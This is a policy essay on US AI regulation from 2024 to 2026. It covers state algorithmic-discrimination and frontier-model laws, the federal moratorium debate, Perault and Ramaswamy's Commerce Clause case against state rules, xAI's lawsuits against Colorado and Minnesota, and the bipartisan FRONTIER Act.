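Legislators introduced dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025, and every one failed. In an interview with Lima-Strong (2025), *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*, Brennen said that Virginia's legislature passed a bill but the governor vetoed it. In Texas, he said, Representative Giovanni Capriglione faced objections from his own party and from civil society groups, and rewrote his bill to deal mainly with the government's own use of AI. Brennen wondered whether the word "discrimination" had put off Republicans worried about "woke ideology", and his team later partly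 attributed the failures to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs. Colorado replaced its own algorithmic discrimination law in 2026.

However, states continued to pass narrower consumer protection laws. At least six new laws in 2026 restrict health insurers' use of AI, and states including Connecticut and Nebraska limited or regulated AI-enabled dynamic pricing.

Rules for frontier models have spread slowly, and only in Democratic states. In his article of July 6, 2026, Brennen described Illinois as the only state about to join California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill that same day (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to have independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor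 JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The California and New York laws do not require these audits. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier oversight laws.

### Bills introduced and laws enacted

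People who want Congress to override state AI laws often cite the number of bills. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Brennen told Lima-Strong that it was "really important" to distinguish bills from laws that had passed. Most bills die in committee, and companies do not have to comply with a bill that has not become law. Legislators may also introduce some bills mainly to campaign on them.

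In the same interview, Brennen estimated that only "a couple dozen" AI bills had passed by mid-2025. His center's published count for July 1 of that year is 121, which is the better figure if AI laws are defined as broadly as the center defines them.

His estimate is close to other organizations' counts, though. A Brookings Institution review reported by PYMNTS (2025) found that 260 AI measures were introduced in the first half of 2025 and 22 passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI and found that 20 had passed. Brennen's center counted 159 for the full year. A legislator who wants to know how active states are can use the larger number, but the smaller one is more relevant to a startup's compliance costs.

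Even a careful count of laws is a poor measure of their effects. The 107 AI laws of 2024 include Colorado's SB 205, which never took effect. Its lighter replacement is also an AI law, so a count can go up when a state regulates less. Some new laws may change very little. Brennen told Lima-Strong that existing state law might already cover much of what the health insurance bills would prohibit. To find out what a law did, researchers would need to look at enforcement, companies' behavior and what happened to the people the law was meant to protect.

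### The case against the moratorium

In a May 2025 Washington Post op-ed, *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating*, Brennen and Sanderson used their count to argue against the proposed ten-year federal moratorium.

Their main objection was that Congress would stop the states without passing any federal law to replace state laws. States had passed 107 AI laws the year before, while Congress had done very little. They also argued that states improve federal law by trying out ideas first. Their example was the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Dozens of states had debated and passed similar laws before Congress acted.

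Brennen and Sanderson conceded that many state proposals were "misguided", that some would hurt innovation, and that state legislators have fewer resources than members of Congress. They also conceded that people's rights vary from state to state and that companies find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty. They wrote that they did not want to leave regulation "to the states alone". Their argument is therefore compatible with a federal law that overrides state laws, provided it has adequate rules of its own.

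Their main objection has some historical support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that writing the replacement often helps to settle which state powers should be removed.

The best reply is *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Fung, 2025), a paper for the center-left Progressive Policy Institute. Fung supported a moratorium but agreed with them that ten years was too long and that a budget bill was the wrong place for it. The paper proposed a three-year pause, passed as ordinary legislation, to give Congress time to write a national framework. Its strongest evidence is the history of privacy law. Dozens of states passed privacy laws while Congress stalled, and Fung argues that federal privacy bills then failed in 2022 and 2024 because legislators were defending their own states' approaches.

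This challenges the claim that state laws help Congress. Both examples may be accurate. The Take It Down Act added a federal crime to state laws that had the same aim, so states had little to lose. A national privacy law would have replaced rules that some states preferred. On this view, state experiments make it easier for Congress to add to state law but harder to replace it. A national AI framework of the kind Fung wants would replace state law.

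The weakness of Fung's proposal is that nothing would force Congress to act during the three-year pause on state laws. Congress had a long time to pass a privacy law and did not, and the pause would remove one source of pressure to act.

Thierer, of the R Street Institute, objected in congressional testimony to the idea of states as laboratories. If companies must follow the strictest rules everywhere, one or two large states end up setting policy for the whole country. This is a serious problem for rules on how a company builds a model, since a developer can't easily train a different one for each state. It is less serious for a narrow rule, such as one on how Iowa's health insurers review claims, and most of the laws in Brennen's count are narrow.

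Supporters also thought critics exaggerated what people would lose. AEI noted that general laws on privacy, fraud and consumer protection would still have applied to AI companies. It also reported that Governor Polis, who had signed Colorado's AI law, backed the moratorium. But general laws would not have replaced everything Brennen and Sanderson wanted to keep, such as a duty to tell patients when an insurer uses AI to deny a claim.

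A later proposal in Congress partly met their objection. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

### What Brennen recommends and what he only describes

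Brennen clearly opposed a moratorium that offered nothing in place of state law. In these works he has not taken an equally clear position on frontier model rules, and his comments describe their politics without arguing that the rules are good or bad. He told Lima-Strong that the RAISE Act's sponsors had tried to answer the main criticisms of SB 1047, and that the act's success in the legislature had renewed interest in similar bills elsewhere. In July 2026 he wrote that blue states were "slowly advancing" such rules, and that a federal frontier law could disrupt them.

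In the op-ed, Brennen defended the states' freedom to try a policy and learn from it, which is different from endorsing each law they pass. One of the op-ed's examples of state action is Wisconsin's requirement for labels on political ads that use AI, although his own experiment had found that such labels can hurt the candidates who comply.

Brennen's center at NYU, like the center at UNC, has received money from both foundations and the technology industry, according to Pluribus News. He nonetheless opposed the moratorium, which many technology companies wanted.

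## 2024–2026: Perault's case against state rules on AI models, and the replies

Brennen defended the states' freedom to legislate while Congress did nothing. Perault agrees that states have a role, but he argues that the Constitution limits what they can do even when Congress has passed no law. He has developed this argument since 2025 with Jai Ramaswamy, a colleague at Andreessen Horowitz.

### National markets and local harms

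Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, propose that Congress govern the national AI market, including how companies develop models, and that states police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices. The two object on constitutional grounds to New York requiring a safety protocol for a model, but not to a New York bill that would make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

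This would leave states more power than the 2025 moratorium, which exempted general laws such as those on fraud. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault said he would also let states pass fraud laws specifically about AI. He objects mainly to "paperwork proposals", such as mandatory audits and impact assessments.

The line is hard to draw. Discrimination is on the list of harms that states should police, yet Perault and Ramaswamy object to Colorado's SB 205, which was about discrimination. They object partly to its method, which was to require precautions in advance. Penalizing harm afterwards can work for an unfair loan refusal, but it works less well for a catastrophe because, as Weil argued, the developer could not pay the damages.

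### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long read this as also limiting the states, even where Congress has not acted. Perault and Ramaswamy describe three principles:

1. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own.
2. A state may not place an excessive burden on interstate commerce.
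3. A state may not regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders.

Few AI bills discriminate in this way, so their case against state rules depends on the second and third principles. Under Pike balancing, a test named after a 1970 case, courts strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gave Perault an example in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, recorded in late 2025. Iowa once banned 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their cargo to smaller trucks at the border. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it was very disruptive and the longer trailers were no more dangerous than the ones Iowa allowed.

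The main obstacle to Perault's argument is a 2023 case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. Farmers estimated that the ban would raise their costs by 9.2%, for a total of $290 million to $348 million. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Farmers could meet California's standard everywhere, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and they could pass at least some of the cost on to customers.

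Four dissenting justices, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the burden was substantial and worried about the effect on farmers who sold nothing in California. Perault and Ramaswamy write that the dissenters would have invalidated the law, but the dissenters would only have sent the case back to a lower court to consider the balancing. Perault and Ramaswamy also point out that six of the nine justices wanted to keep Pike balancing. A challenge to an AI law is therefore possible, although the pork farmers lost under the same test.

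The case weakened the third principle too. Mezzina concludes that a state law is not invalid just because it has practical effects elsewhere. California can ban in-state sales of pork from mistreated pigs. A California law making it illegal to mistreat pigs in Iowa if the pork later reached California would be more vulnerable, because it would directly regulate the farm. Some courts still enforce this limit. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled prices for out-of-state sales.

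### The argument against the RAISE Act

Perault and Ramaswamy applied these principles to New York's RAISE Act in September 2025, before Governor Hochul negotiated her changes. The bill covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state."

Suppose a large developer in Washington State trains a model there and puts it online for anyone to download. A company it has never dealt with then uses the model in a product sold in New York. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, the developer could now be liable under New York law. A pork farmer could stop selling in California, but the developer can't withdraw from New York because it doesn't control who downloads the model. It also can't comply for New York alone, since a safety protocol covers the whole model.

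This is their strongest point, but it applies mainly to open-source models. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on the podcast, said a company running its own website may be able to block users by location. Kedem added that, to avoid a constitutional problem, courts might read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only products used or sold in the state.

The third lawyer, William Jay, was more worried about laws that stop a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state. The filing may cost little, but the company would need that state's permission to do business in the rest of the country. All three lawyers were guests of a firm that opposes these laws, but they still described the legal question as unsettled.

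The argument about costs is weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy say that AI companies often can't pass compliance costs on to customers, because all the leading models have free versions and there is "simply no price to raise." They accept that a judge might see free access as merely a company's preferred way of doing business, but reply that a New York law could then end free access for every American. But the leading companies also sell subscriptions and business services, and could recover some of the cost from those customers.

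They also give no estimate of what the RAISE Act would cost a developer. They do quote an estimate that a California bill, AB 1018, could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that is the cost to California's own local government agencies, so it is poor evidence of a burden on interstate commerce.

They cite a study of Europe's privacy law as evidence of the effect on small companies. They say it found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. Even if those figures are right, they are a poor guide to the RAISE Act, because it was written to exclude small developers, while Europe's privacy law applies to small businesses too.

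Perault and Ramaswamy claim that the RAISE Act did not include "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI." Yet they also warn that it could stop a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a rule that does this is a safety provision. Hochul's changes removed that rule, which eliminated the burden Perault and Ramaswamy considered most serious for startups. The final act relies more on disclosure, so their doubts about its benefits are now more convincing.

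Defenders of these laws expect disclosure to have benefits of its own. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that without enforcement, companies will lower their safety standards to keep up with rivals. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, argues that disclosure gives policymakers evidence they lack.

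Perault and Ramaswamy reply that a malicious developer could complete the required procedures and still release something harmful. They add that studying catastrophic risks could distract a small company from more routine safety problems. Neither reply addresses Bores's concern about well-meaning companies that cut corners to keep up with competitors. But Bores's argument is also a prediction, and the New York law has not yet taken effect.

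### Do the laws burden startups?

The law professor Peter Salib, who is skeptical of most AI regulation, defended the RAISE Act in June 2025. Salib (2025) points out in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that both that bill and SB 1047 had a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Very few startups have that much to spend on computing, and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

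This answers much of what Perault and Ramaswamy say about small developers. They write that the state proposals of the time would bind all open-source developers, which was not true of the RAISE Act. They also say the bill would cover many models because developers now commonly use distillation. But the $100 million threshold applied to a company's total spending on training frontier models, so a startup could not cross it just by distilling someone else's model cheaply.

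Their description of a developer blocked by "a plaintiff in New York" is also misleading. Salib notes that private parties could not sue under the bill, so the plaintiff would have to be the state's attorney general.

Startups could still suffer indirectly. Many build their products on large developers' open models and would lose out if a state law made those developers stop releasing them. That worry was plausible while the bill could block a release, but it is less plausible now. The complaint about small companies fits some other laws better, such as Colorado's replacement for SB 205, which has no exemption for small organizations.

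Salib also doubted that state safety laws would conflict much. He argued that one law can't create a patchwork, and that later states would find it easier to copy the first law than to write an incompatible one. New York did largely copy California's law. Illinois then added yearly audits, so companies face some differences, though only three states have passed such laws.

### Evidence for judges

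Perault's case depends on costs and benefits that nobody has measured well. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) acknowledge that courts rarely have systematic data on either. They quote two legal scholars who think federal courts cannot do Pike balancing rigorously without a "sea change" in how they approach such cases.

They propose collecting the evidence before and after a law passes. Every state AI bill would come with a statement of its expected costs, the size of the problem it addresses, and the cheaper alternatives that legislators rejected. A government office would review the law every six to twelve months to see whether the predictions were right.

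The federal office that analyzes the costs and benefits of federal regulations would do the same for state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary thought might be too burdensome. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously. States would also run pilot programs, for instance by letting some companies operate under modified rules for a fixed period, and publish the results. These pilots resemble the experiments that Perault and Brennen recommended in 2023.

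Ramaswamy and Perault also want to help judges use the evidence. Federal officials and state attorneys general would submit it to the courts. The attorney general of the state that passed the law would describe its benefits, and attorneys general of other states could describe the costs to their residents. Judges could get training in economics and perhaps help from expert fellows.

Better data would improve many of these cases, including some where it helped a state defend its law. But the proposals would probably make costs easier to see than benefits. A company knows what it paid its lawyers, but after six months reviewers couldn't tell whether a safety rule had prevented a rare disaster or done nothing. Federal officials would also choose which state laws to analyze, and the current administration wants to overturn many of them.

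The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

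Even accurate figures would not settle a case, because the courts have not said how far costs must outweigh benefits to be "clearly excessive". Ramaswamy and Perault ask whether $3 of costs for every $1 of benefits would be enough, or whether it would take $4. On the podcast, Perault said he was puzzled by criticism of the proposals. He thought judges would do the balancing anyway and should not do it "on vibes."

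These proposals are in some tension with Perault's opposition to disclosure laws. He wants better evidence about regulation, but the safety reports that California requires provide evidence about the risks that regulation is meant to reduce. A judge would need both kinds of evidence to do the balancing properly.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The Commerce Clause argument seemed close to a real test in April 2026. On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which counts Andreessen Horowitz among its investors, sued to block Colorado's SB 205. According to HR Dive, xAI claimed that the law violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the Constitution's due process and equal protection guarantees. Its Commerce Clause objection was that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, even if the interaction happened in another state (JURIST's *Colorado sued by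 xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026)).

The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, its first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, the court suspended enforcement of SB 205 because both sides had asked for a pause (Gibson, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026), so the order is not evidence that xAI's arguments were right.

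In May, Colorado replaced the law that xAI had challenged. The court's order gave xAI 28 days after new legislation or rules to amend its complaint or ask for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the litigation as continuing.

In July, xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Under Perault's division of labor, states would regulate this kind of harm. The suit relies on the First Amendment, so it would not test his Commerce Clause theory. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September a judge refused to block the ban, largely because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and that the company has appealed. Companies may keep fighting state AI laws in court even if states regulate only harmful uses.

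### Spending against Alex Bores

Andreessen Horowitz has also opposed state AI regulation through election spending. It is one of several large donors to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favors light regulation of AI. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, the network as a whole spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

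Bores lost the June 23 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The advertising may have made a difference in such a close race, but Lasher also had the retiring congressman's support and $10 million in spending from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg.

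Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Newsday), but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that future candidates would be scared off. Fortune (2026) reported that groups that favor stronger AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups on the other side.

### The FRONTIER Act

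Perault wants Congress to govern the national AI market, but he and his firm also oppose some of the main rules Congress might adopt, so his objection to such rules is not only that states are writing them. On the 2026 podcast with Perault, his colleague Collin McCune said many Democrats wanted a federal law with safety disclosures like those in California's SB 53. Perault replied that these were "things we would strongly oppose", because they would put startups at a disadvantage.

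He was more open to having a federal agency offer a range of affordable safety tests, so customers could compare the results. He opposed requiring a model to reach a certain score before release, which he considered a form of licensing. He also opposed voluntary certification that gives companies legal protection, because small companies might find it harder to get certified.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill with several of these features on July 23, 2026. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors presented it as a single national standard for the most advanced models. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes three tiers of developer:

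| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on new models and serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework and have an auditor check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years | Also have a licensed outside organization judge whether the safety practices are good enough |

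The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Perault's worry about startups is a weak objection to the audits, because a company wouldn't need one until it had spent at least $1 billion. The reporting duties have no minimum revenue, but few small companies train models of that size.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than Perault proposes. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on model development in general while leaving the use of AI to the states, which is close to what he and Ramaswamy propose. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that draft.

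King considers this a sensible compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the new system of outside auditors would take years to set up. The preemption would also have no end date. This resembles Brennen's objection to the moratorium, although this time Congress would also be passing federal rules. The gap could be dangerous if states had to stop regulating before the federal system worked.

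On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still not public. Under floor preemption, Illinois could probably keep its yearly audits, and other states could add stricter rules. Companies would get a federal minimum, but not the single national standard that the industry wants.

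The original bill went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
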